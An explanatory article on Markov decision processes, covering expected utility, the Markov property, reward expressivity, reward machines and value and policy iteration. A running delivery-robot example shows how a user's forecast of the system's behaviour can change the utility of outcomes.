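# Markov decision processes as models of systems with utility functions, and their limits when utility depends on predictions

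## Utility, outcomes and forecasts

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that acts step by step, under uncertainty, to get the outcomes it values. It came out of operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, stores and fleets, and people now use it in economics, ecology, health care and machine learning. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, whose name also refers to the model's main restriction, that what happens next can depend only on the present situation and action. Many practical problems fit this restriction if the situation is described in enough detail. Problems in which the value of an outcome depends on what somebody expected the system to do are harder to fit, and some do not fit at all.

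### Outcomes and expected utility

For example, a delivery robot might work out of a depot in a small town. At each step of its day, the robot is at some corner with some battery charge and some parcels still on board, and it drives on, waits, or turns back to recharge. What happens next depends partly on chance, since a van may block a street or a customer may be slow to answer the door. One customer plans her day around what she expects the robot to do. If she thinks her parcel will come in the morning, she stays home and leaves her errands for later.

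An action is what the robot does at a single step. An outcome is the whole run of events from when the robot leaves the depot until it returns, including every street it took and the time of every delivery. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents* (2020) follows the usual practice of building the utility of a finite run, or episode, from the rewards the system receives at each step. Saying that the robot "values" a punctual delivery is shorthand, since the numbers may come from the company that owns it and the mathematics doesn't require the robot to want anything.

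Because of luck, the robot cannot pick an outcome outright. It can only pick an action, which makes some outcomes more probable and others less. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that action:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, her utility is 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of taking it is therefore 5 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

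If we change the utilities for dry-but-encumbered, wet and dry-and-free to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order but the advice flips, because taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The advice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. These gaps represent how much risk of the worst outcome a person would accept for a chance of the best. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the advice. Utility is also not the same as money. In the entry's example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper cannot.

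*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends. It also describes four challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. An MDP assumes the theory, and the problem that arises when utility depends on predictions is separate from all four.

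### From single actions to policies

Whether to take the umbrella is one choice, but the robot makes hundreds in a day. The obvious way to plan them is to calculate the expected utility of every possible sequence of actions and choose the best. With only two options at each of twenty steps, there are already more than a million sequences. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) judged this approach often impractical, and nearly impossible when chance affects the results. A fixed sequence also works poorly in that case, because the robot may face a blocked street that the sequence did not allow for.

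Richard Bellman, an American mathematician, looked instead for a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action based on the system's current situation. A policy covers situations that may never come up, and it can include random choices. For example, it might send the robot to the resident's street first on half of all days, picked at random. Because a decision determines only the probabilities of what follows, Bellman measured a policy by its average result.

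One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a single delicate machine. On each run, the machine either brings out a fixed fraction of the gold left in the mine or breaks for good, with odds that differ between the mines. The best policy is to send the machine to the mine with the better ratio of expected gain to expected loss on the next run. In memoirs excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), Bellman recalled his surprise that the answer came most easily as a decision rather than a formula for the amount of gold. He came to think of a solution as "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do".

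Bellman took up such problems in the summer of 1949, when a colleague suggested them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, motivated the mathematics with a factory machine that may produce a good item, produce a defective one or break down, with odds that depend on its age. The operator has to decide when to inspect the machine and which parts to replace, based on how many items it has made since the last check of each source of trouble.

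Ronald Howard reached the same kind of model while working on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck, as he described in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard, 2002). The model sorted customers into about 50 states, and they moved between states each season. The best mailing policy balanced immediate expected profit against the effect of a mailing on the states customers would move to later. The model predicted that this policy would bring a gain of a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. Howard published a book on the method in 1960.

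Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its policy by trial and error, later adopted the framework. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a direct way to solve Markov decision problems when nobody knows the probabilities in advance.

### Who predicts what

A forecast here is the set of probabilities, usually written q, that a user assigns to what the system will do. The user is anyone who deals with the system. For the resident, q can be a single number, her probability that the robot comes in the morning. It describes her belief, which may be badly wrong about what the robot will do.

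Most of the predictions involved in a system like this cause no problem for an MDP. For example, the robot's own program estimates how long it will take to travel along a street at noon. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) treats much of what a learning system knows as forecasts of this sort, each of them a function of the state. Since the state already determines these forecasts, an MDP can represent them.

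People also predict the robot's behaviour for their own planning. For example, the garage that services it estimates next month's mileage and orders tyres. If the estimate is too high, the garage has spare tyres, but the error doesn't affect the robot's utility, which depends only on deliveries and energy.

The resident's case is different because her prediction changes how good the outcome is. If a parcel arrives at three in the afternoon, she may have wasted the morning waiting at home or just returned from her errands, depending on when she expected it. The same streets and delivery times can therefore have different utilities. Only this case causes the difficulty, and it occurs when changing the forecast alone, with everything the robot does held fixed, changes expected utility.

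Utility is usually a number attached to each outcome. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009), a paper on models that predict a process from its past, instead defines utility by the effect of the user's predictions. One simple version scores a prediction by its squared distance from the actual outcome. This definition causes difficulty for an MDP when the system being predicted is itself choosing actions to raise that utility.

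### When the forecast changes the outcome

Rail passengers mind a 70-minute journey more if it was scheduled to take 60 minutes than if it was scheduled to take 70. Rossa, Smith and Batley (2024), in *The valuation of delays in passenger rail using journey satisfaction data*, estimated from a British passenger survey that a minute of delay on arrival weighs as much as 4 to 9 minutes of scheduled journey. Even at the low end, the late train counts as 60 + 10 × 4 = 100 minutes, compared with 70 for the punctual one.

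Rossa (2022) reports a wider range from the literature, 1 to 6.5, and suggests that the penalty arises because travellers can leave a margin for disruption they anticipate but often cannot predict the longer delays. These multipliers are an imperfect measure of surprise because they compare lateness with timetabled time, not announced delays with unannounced ones. Still, a passenger who learns of a delay the evening before can get up later or move a meeting, unlike one who discovers it on the platform.

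Rail planners can act on the forecast by adding spare minutes, known as recovery time, to the timetable. Ojeda Cabral (2021) found that most passengers support the practice and 13% disapprove of it as a way to reduce lateness.

Sometimes the forecast changes little except how an event feels. Michigan Public (2024) ran a story about a San Francisco man whose driverless taxi signalled left at an intersection and then did not turn. He said he does the same thing all the time, but he had expected the robot to be perfect.

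In traffic, a forecast can also change what other people do, and so change the events it predicts. A driver at a junction gives way or goes first depending on what she expects the other car to do. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she is sure that a Waymo, one of Alphabet's driverless taxis, will stop for her. Other locals think the cars have become more assertive. If they are right, her forecast may be going out of date.

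That is one anecdote, and the research is more mixed. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers took advantage of automated cars that drove defensively more often than they did of human drivers, while moderate and defensive drivers made similar decisions with both. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, pedestrians were more willing to exploit automated vehicles when they expected less risk from them than from human drivers, and some described crossing "without hesitation". The effect is real enough to model, but its size depends on who is predicting the car's behavior.

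*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses cautious cars to show why the distinction between action and policy matters when utility depends on predictions. In a hypothetical trial, an automated car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers do not know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks well worth the extra travel time. Then the company sells thousands of cars that are always careful. Other drivers learn this and start to cut in, so journeys take much longer than the trial suggested and part of the safety benefit disappears. The trial measured the effect of a careful action while other drivers' forecast of the car's behaviour stayed fixed, but selling the cars changed the policy and therefore the forecast.

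The resident's parcel is a small example of the same thing. Suppose a morning delivery is worth 10 and an afternoon delivery 8, minus 6 times the probability she had given to the delivery time that did not happen. With these invented figures, the best action depends on q.

| Her probability of a morning delivery | Utility if the robot comes in the morning | Utility if it comes in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
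| q = 0.9 | 10 − 6 × 0.1 = 9.4 | 8 − 6 × 0.9 = 2.6 |
| q = 0.2 | 10 − 6 × 0.8 = 5.2 | 8 − 6 × 0.2 = 6.8 |

The two actions are equally good at q = 1/3. The robot should come in the morning if q is higher and in the afternoon if q is lower, even though mornings are better in themselves.

Like the weather in the walker's case, the resident's forecast is already settled when the robot chooses. But carrying an umbrella has no bearing on whether it rains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two standard definitions of expected utility can give different results when acts and circumstances are not probabilistically independent, and the best-known example is a predictor who has anticipated the choice. A resident who understands the robot's routine is such a predictor, so her forecast is not independent of the robot's choice.

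Whether the problem still fits a Markov decision process therefore depends on where her forecast q comes from, even though the utility formula stays the same. If she types q into an app the night before, the robot can read it much as it reads its battery gauge. If she bases q on last week's deliveries, today's delivery affects next week's forecast. If she knows the robot's program well enough, any change in its policy changes q immediately, before any parcel has moved.

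## Writing a decision problem as a Markov decision process

We can more easily tell whether the resident's forecast fits the model if we first write down the robot's problem without her. A modeller has to supply a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, rewards R, a discount factor γ and a start state s₀. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this same list. Some authors drop the start state because they want a policy that is best from every state.

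### The parts of the model

A simple model of the robot includes only its battery, which has two states, High and Low. In High the robot's only action is to deliver. In Low it can either charge or deliver slowly. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, so for each state and action these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. The reward R is the number the robot receives for each step.

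| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | deliver | 5 | High with probability 0.5, Low with probability 0.5 |
| Low | charge | 0 | High |
| Low | deliver slowly | 2 | Low |

In symbols, T(High, deliver, Low) = 0.5 and T(Low, charge, High) = 1. The robot leaves the depot charged, so the start state is High.

The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward k steps ahead counts for 0.9ᵏ of its face value. Suppose the robot delivers and stays in High, delivers again and drops to Low, charges, and then delivers once more. Its return over these four steps is 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 5, or about 13.1. A company might discount because it wants its money early, or because it expects the robot to have a 10% chance of breaking down for good after every step, which gives the same calculation. Discounting also keeps the return of an endless run finite, since no run in this problem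 can be worth more than 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50.

Values can be sensitive to small changes in γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless reward by over 10%. The right γ also depends on the length of a time step, since longer steps need more discounting per step, just as a yearly interest rate is higher than a monthly one.

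Rewards are often the hardest part to get right, and rewarding progress as well as results can change which policy is best. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If she has no penalty for getting slower, her best plan is to alternate between getting slower and getting faster forever. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if they have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for each state. With rewards of this form, the runner loses what she gained from improving when she gets slower again.

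The only real decision in the battery problem is in the Low state, where charging gives up a reward of 2 now for the chance of rewards of 5 later.

### Testing the Markov property

The model fits only if it has the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, whatever happened earlier. To test this, the modeller checks for each state and action whether any fact about the past would change these probabilities.

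For example, suppose the battery always dies on the fourth slow delivery in a row. To predict whether the next slow delivery will succeed, the modeller needs to know how many the robot has just made in a row, as well as that it is in Low. The modeller therefore has to split Low into four states, one for each count from zero to three. If rush hour drains the battery faster, the state also has to include the time of day. It can leave out the name of the last street if that doesn't affect what happens next.

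Records of past runs can also show that the state is missing a fact. Suppose the robot drops to Low after half of all its deliveries from High, but after 70% of those that follow two other deliveries. The state then probably leaves something out, such as how full the battery is within the range that counts as High.

Rewards need the same test, because they can fail it even when the transitions pass. For example, the battery may behave exactly as the table describes while a customer pays according to what the robot did an hour ago.

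### From whole outcomes to sums of rewards

Defining the utility of a whole run as the sum of its rewards limits which utility functions the model can represent. A delivery worth 5 must be worth 5 whether or not the robot dropped a parcel earlier in the day, unless the state records the drop.

The usual justification begins with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who worked out when preferences behave like expected utilities. Their axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state four of them:

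- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

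Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its scale and zero point. The theorem dates from the 1940s, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof. Most of the later problems with forecasts concern Independence, because a lottery can change what a user expects.

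These axioms only provide a utility for each complete history. One can always turn such a utility into rewards by giving the robot, at every step, a reward equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. But as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, this reward depends on the entire history. An MDP needs a reward that depends only on the latest step, which requires a further condition about time.

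Pitis's main condition is dynamic consistency. Just before acting, the agent ranks plans for what to do afterwards. Just after acting, while it still doesn't know the result, it should rank them the same way. Both rankings satisfy the four axioms, so each has a utility function, and two utility functions for the same ranking can differ only in scale and zero point. For an action a in state s followed by a plan Π, it follows that

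U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)],

where E is the average over possible next states. The shift in zero point is the reward, and the change of scale is the discount. Pitis also assumes that the agent is indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour, and that the far future eventually stops mattering.

Bowling and colleagues use a single condition, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The difference in utility between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step but not on A or B:

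u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this becomes u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A), where r(t) is the utility of the step alone. Applying the rule to each step of A in turn gives the return r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + ⋯. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and the condition on time.

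The discount in this result can change from step to step. For a fixed discount, like the battery problem's 0.9, Shakerinava and colleagues require the same γ for every step. Pitis shows with an example that reasonable preferences can violate this condition. A walker follows one of three parallel paths along a cliff forever and can jump down a level but not climb back. The utilities Pitis assigns to seven routes satisfy every axiom, but no three-state MDP with a fixed discount can reproduce them. With γ = 0.9, matching five of the routes forces the other two to have utilities of −30 and −20 instead of the assigned 100 and 0.

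This matters less if the system finds the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, there is an MDP with that fixed discount in which the same policy is best and has the correct utility. But the MDP can rank worse policies in the wrong order, and a system that never finds the best policy has to choose among those worse policies.

More recent work questions which lotteries the axioms should cover. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies Independence to chance events in the environment but not to an agent's own random choices. Machine learning systems often receive a bonus for acting randomly, which follows from the axioms under this restriction but breaks them if Independence also covers the agent's own random choices.

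### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. A theorem by Bowling and colleagues gives the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

Abel and colleagues looked for goals that no Markov reward function can express. One of their tasks has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one of the states. For example, the robot might repeatedly pass two street corners in turn, using the left or the right pavement at each. The owner wants it to use different sides at the two corners but doesn't care which side it uses at which corner.

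Suppose the robot's choice of side has no effect on where it goes next. Its return is then a number for the side it uses at the first corner plus a number for the side it uses at the second. No reward can make left-then-right beat left-then-left and also make right-then-left beat right-then-right, because the first requires the right side to score higher at the second corner and the second requires the left side to score higher there. Similarly, on a grid where the state is the robot's position, no Markov reward makes "always move in the same direction" better than every other policy.

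Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the condition on time, since the better side at the second corner depends on what the robot did at the first. In another of the 2021 examples, the goal favours one policy over another even though the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, because both produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals rank histories, so they don't count this as a goal. Excluding it is reasonable when people care only about what the robot does, but less so when they can read its program and care about what it would have done.

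A modeller can check whether a Markov reward exists for a given task. The method of Abel and colleagues starts with a list of acceptable policies and adds every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It calculates how often each policy is expected to visit each state, giving later visits less weight, and then searches for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and all the others worse. The search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It either finds such a reward or shows that none exists.

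Abel and colleagues used this method on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Failures are therefore not limited to hand-picked examples, but the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in practice, because the sets were random rather than chosen to describe how someone wanted a machine to behave.

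The theorem shows only that some environments have inexpressible tasks. Abel and Ho informally restate it as showing that every finite environment has them. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a modeller can express any set of acceptable policies by giving the acceptable actions a higher reward than the rest.

Some goals fail because they violate one or more of the original four axioms. For example, the company might want as much revenue as possible while keeping average energy use at 10 units a day or less. Plan A earns 10 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 20 but uses 12, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the robot follows a third plan, C, on a random half of days, earning 5 and using 4 units. Mixing B with C earns 12.5 on average and uses 8 units, while mixing A with C earns 7.5 and uses 7. The company now prefers the mixture containing B, which violates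 Independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs, which limit the average of a second reward, can violate both Independence and Continuity.

Goals that put safety above everything else break Continuity. If no number of deliveries could justify even a tiny increase in the chance of injuring someone, no mixture of a good day and an injury is exactly as good as an ordinary day. Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences still have a utility, but it is a list of numbers instead of one. The robot compares the chance of injury first and considers deliveries only to break ties. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) also uses several rewards, and shows that together they can pick out any set of deterministic policies (those that make no random choices).

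Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these results. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals whose values cannot be compared, because such goals violate Completeness. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but treats open-ended evolution as a different kind of goal-directed behaviour, in which an organism's final goal is to persist. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing rewards with explicit goals and constraints, partly because policies that maximise reward are hard to interpret.

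Abel and Ho take a milder view and treat Markov reward as one way among many to express goals. Average reward, constraints and strict priorities can all express goals that it cannot. Its advantage is that it works with Bellman's dynamic programming and most algorithms already in use. These works disagree about whether the goals people care about satisfy the theorem's axioms, but none of them refutes the theorem.

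### Putting history into the state

When a reward depends on the past, the usual fix is to add the relevant fact to the state. Suppose two flats, A and B, share a contract that pays the robot a bonus of 10 only if it serves both, and each visit subtracts 1 for energy. The reward for serving B is then −1 if the robot hasn't served A and 9 if it has. The battery level and the action are the same in both cases, so the reward isn't Markov unless the state also records whether the robot has served A.

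It also fails the condition on time. Going home is worth 0, so serving B is worth 1 less than going home if the robot has not yet served A, and 9 more if it has. The factor γ(t) for serving A would have to be −9, but discount factors cannot be negative.

To repair the model, the modeller adds a record of which doors the robot has served.

| Record | Serve A | Serve B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −1, record becomes "A only" | −1, record becomes "B only" |
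| A only | −1, record unchanged | 9, record becomes "both" |
| B only | 9, record becomes "both" | −1, record unchanged |
| both | −1, record unchanged | −1, record unchanged |

Each reward now depends only on the current record and action, but the model is larger. Two battery levels and four records make 8 states instead of 2. With ten doors there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records and so 2,048 states. If the robot must serve the ten doors in a fixed order, the record can be just the number of doors served, which gives 11 records and 22 states.

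Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, turned this repair into a general tool. A reward machine is a small device with a finite number of internal states, which moves between them when certain events happen and issues rewards as it goes. To define one, the modeller lists:

- the internal states U, including a start state u₀, and a set F of final states
- a rule for which internal state comes next, given the current one and the latest events
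- a rule for what reward to pay in each internal state

A labelling function outputs the events that have just happened. In one example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine stays in its start state until the robot picks up the coffee, then moves to a second state. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot breaks a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward.

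The combined system is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state, so its number of states is the number of environment states multiplied by the number of machine states, including the final ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy has the same expected return in this MDP as in the original problem. In their experiments, learning systems given the machine's structure needed less experience to find good policies, because they could learn each stage of a task separately.

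A version of this office appears in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), where a robot earns 1, 2 and 10 for three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in the right order. A record of how many it has completed needs four values. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that giving a learner a perfect reading of the reward machine's state makes such a problem Markov. An experimenter can then see how the learner does when it doesn't have to remember anything.

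A finite machine can tell whether the robot has visited a corner at least five times, but it cannot give a reward that depends on the exact number of visits if that number has no upper limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore gives the machine a stack, a memory that can grow as needed. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total of past rewards to the state. Abel and Ho describe this as useful for goals such as keeping the total within a certain range. Either addition can make the number of states infinite.

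Including a running total of reward in the state also helps to model some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state includes the first reward. Even then, preferences of this kind can still violate Independence, because a penalty on variance is not an average over outcomes.

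A modeller could, in principle, always put the entire history into the state. In the battery problem, each history can continue in two ways at every step, counting the choice in Low, so there are more than a billion histories after 30 steps. Pitis reduces the number by merging two histories if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. This keeps only the differences that matter for preferences, although there can still be infinitely many. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly starts from preferences over full histories and then looks for a smaller state that preserves them.

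All of these repairs rely on a fact that is already settled when the robot acts, such as which doors it has served or what forecast the resident typed into an app the night before.

### When the robot cannot see the state

If the battery gauge is unreliable, the battery has a definite level that the robot doesn't know. The robot then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which it receives readings that depend on the state but do not reveal it. The standard solution replaces the unknown state with a belief state, which is the probability the robot assigns to each possible state. After one delivery from High, it assigns High a probability of 0.5. If the gauge shows "full" 90% of the time in High and 20% of the time in Low, a reading of "full" raises the probability of High to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82. The belief contains everything in the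 past actions and readings that helps predict the next step, so a model with beliefs as its states has the Markov property again. This model is much harder to solve because its states are a continuous range of probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of two battery levels. The belief is the robot's estimate of its own battery level and is different from the resident's forecast q.

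## Computing the best policy when the model is known

If the battery gauge is reliable and the company knows every entry in the battery table, it can calculate the best policy. It could compare whole policies, because the only choice is whether to charge or deliver slowly in Low. But a problem with S states and A actions in each state has Aˢ deterministic policies, which soon becomes too many to compare. The standard methods instead calculate what each state is worth.

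### The Bellman equations

The return from a state is the reward for the first step plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. Averaging over chance and over the policy's own random choices gives two equations for any policy π that looks only at the current state:

V(s) = Σ π(a given s) × Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

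A state is worth the average of its actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. An action is worth its expected reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. For the best policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

V∗(s) = the largest value of R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V∗(s′) over all actions a.

This is the Bellman optimality equation. In the battery problem it becomes

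V∗(High) = 5 + 0.45 × V∗(High) + 0.45 × V∗(Low)

V∗(Low) = the larger of 0.9 × V∗(High) and 2 + 0.9 × V∗(Low).

The equation holds because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the robot reached it. A robot in Low has the same options, with the same odds and rewards, whether it has just made one delivery or fifty. The best continuation also does not depend on what the policy does elsewhere, in states the robot will not visit from here. Changing the rule for one state leaves the rewards and transitions in every other state as they were, so the robot never has to choose badly in one state in order to do well in another. (A resident who can read the robot's program may upset this, since her forecast can respond to what the robot would do on a street it never reaches.)

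### Why a deterministic policy is enough

A policy could use the robot's whole history or choose actions at random, but in a finite MDP neither can raise the best expected return. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun prove this in the 2022 draft of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. After the first step of a policy that depends on history, the rest of it is itself a policy starting from the new state. The robot could follow that same policy after any other first step that led there, so the best value from that state doesn't depend on the history.

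Choosing randomly between actions doesn't help, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, and an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. If charging is worth 31 and delivering slowly is worth 30, tossing a coin between them is worth 30.5. The robot therefore loses nothing by taking an action with the highest Q∗ in each state. If two actions tie for the highest Q∗, it can use either one or a mixture.

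This one policy is best from every starting state. The proof assumes that a best action exists. *The Fundamental Theorem*, from RL Theory's online lecture notes, gives a counterexample with infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, where action a earns 1 − 1/a. For every action there is a better one, so no policy is optimal, although the robot can earn arbitrarily close to 1.

### Value iteration

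Value iteration starts with a guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and uses the result as the next guess. Each pass through all the states is called a sweep. Here are the sweeps for the battery problem, starting with a guess of zero for every state.

| Sweep | Value of High | Low, if it charges | Low, if it delivers slowly | Value of Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
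| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.69 | 7.34 | 6.05 | 7.34 |

In the first sweep only the immediate rewards count, so delivering slowly looks better in Low. In the second sweep, High is worth 5, so charging is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while delivering slowly is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Charging becomes the best action in Low and remains so in every later sweep.

The values after k sweeps from zero are the best expected returns over a run of k steps. In Low, the robot should charge if it has two or more steps left, but with one step left it should deliver slowly, because it will never use the extra charge. When a run has a fixed end, the best policy may therefore depend on the time remaining, which the modeller can add to the state. Planning a twenty-step run takes twenty sweeps of three calculations each, or 60 in total, and the planner does not have to list whole sequences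 of actions.

In an endless run, the sweeps settle down because each one shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses at the values to at most γ times its previous size. Let d be the largest gap in any state before a sweep. For a given action, the rewards are the same under both guesses and cancel out, which leaves γ times an average of the old gaps, so the new gap is at most γd. Choosing the best action cannot widen the gap, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most γd in every place, their largest entries also differ by at most γd.

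Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks gaps in this way a contraction. It can have only one solution, because if there were two, a sweep would have to leave both unchanged while also bringing them closer together, which is impossible. Each sweep reduces the gap between the current guess and the solution to at most γ times its previous size, so the error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ times the initial error. The true values in the battery problem are 34.48 for High and 31.03 for Low, so the largest error starts at 34.48 and falls to 29.48, 26.53 and 23.79 over the first three sweeps.

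A modeller can bound the number of sweeps in advance. No return in this problem exceeds 50, so the error after k sweeps is at most 50 × 0.9ᵏ, and 81 sweeps bring it below 0.01. Raising γ to 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, would raise the ceiling on returns to 500 and the number of sweeps needed for the same accuracy to 1,077.

The modeller can also decide when to stop from the sweeps alone. If the latest sweep changed no value by more than δ, the next can change a value by at most γδ, the one after that by at most γ²δ, and so on, for a total of at most γδ / (1 − γ). In the battery problem this total is 9δ, so to get every value right to within 0.01, the modeller can stop once a sweep changes no value by more than 0.0011.

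The smallest and largest changes in a sweep give bounds on each state's true value. Adding nine times the smallest change to a state's current estimate gives a lower bound, and adding nine times the largest gives an upper bound. In the third sweep, High rises by 2.54 and Low by 2.84, so the true value of High must lie between 33.6 and 36.2, even though its current estimate is only 10.69. The exercises in *MDP algorithms* include a proof that these bounds never get looser from one sweep to the next.

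The company wants a policy more than it wants exact values. It can use the greedy policy, which chooses the action that looks best under the current value estimates. RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* shows that if the estimates are within ε of the true values, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε / (1 − γ), which is 18ε here. Always delivering loses 11.03 in Low compared with the best policy, so estimates within 0.6 of the true values are accurate enough to rule it out.

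This guarantee is conservative. The sweeps find the best policy while the values are still about 26 too low, because the choice in Low depends only on the difference between the two values. Charging is better whenever High is worth at least 2.23 more than Low, and errors that lower both values by similar amounts barely change that difference.

### Policy iteration

Howard devised another method, policy iteration, for the Sears catalogue mailings, which he had been planning with value iteration. It works on complete policies and repeats two steps:

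1. Evaluate the current policy by solving the Bellman equations for its values.
2. In each state, switch to the action with the highest Q under those values.

Suppose the robot begins by always delivering. The equations are then linear because they contain no maximum. V(Low) = 2 + 0.9 × V(Low) gives 20 for Low, and V(High) = 5 + 0.45 × V(High) + 0.45 × 20 gives 25.45 for High. Charging in Low would be worth 0.9 × 25.45 = 22.91, which is more than 20, so the new policy charges in Low.

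The robot's new policy is worth 34.48 in High and 31.03 in Low. In Low, delivering slowly once and then returning to this policy would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 31.03 = 29.93, which is less than 31.03. The policy doesn't change, so the method stops.

The figure of 22.91 is for a robot that charges once and then goes back to always delivering. If the robot also charges the next time it reaches Low, it gains again in the same way from that point. Repeating the argument shows that charging every time is at least as good as charging once, and in this case it is much better.

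Every round that changes the values raises at least one of them and lowers none, so the method cannot repeat an earlier policy. Because there are finitely many policies, it must end. When no switch raises any value, the values satisfy the optimality equation and the policy is optimal.

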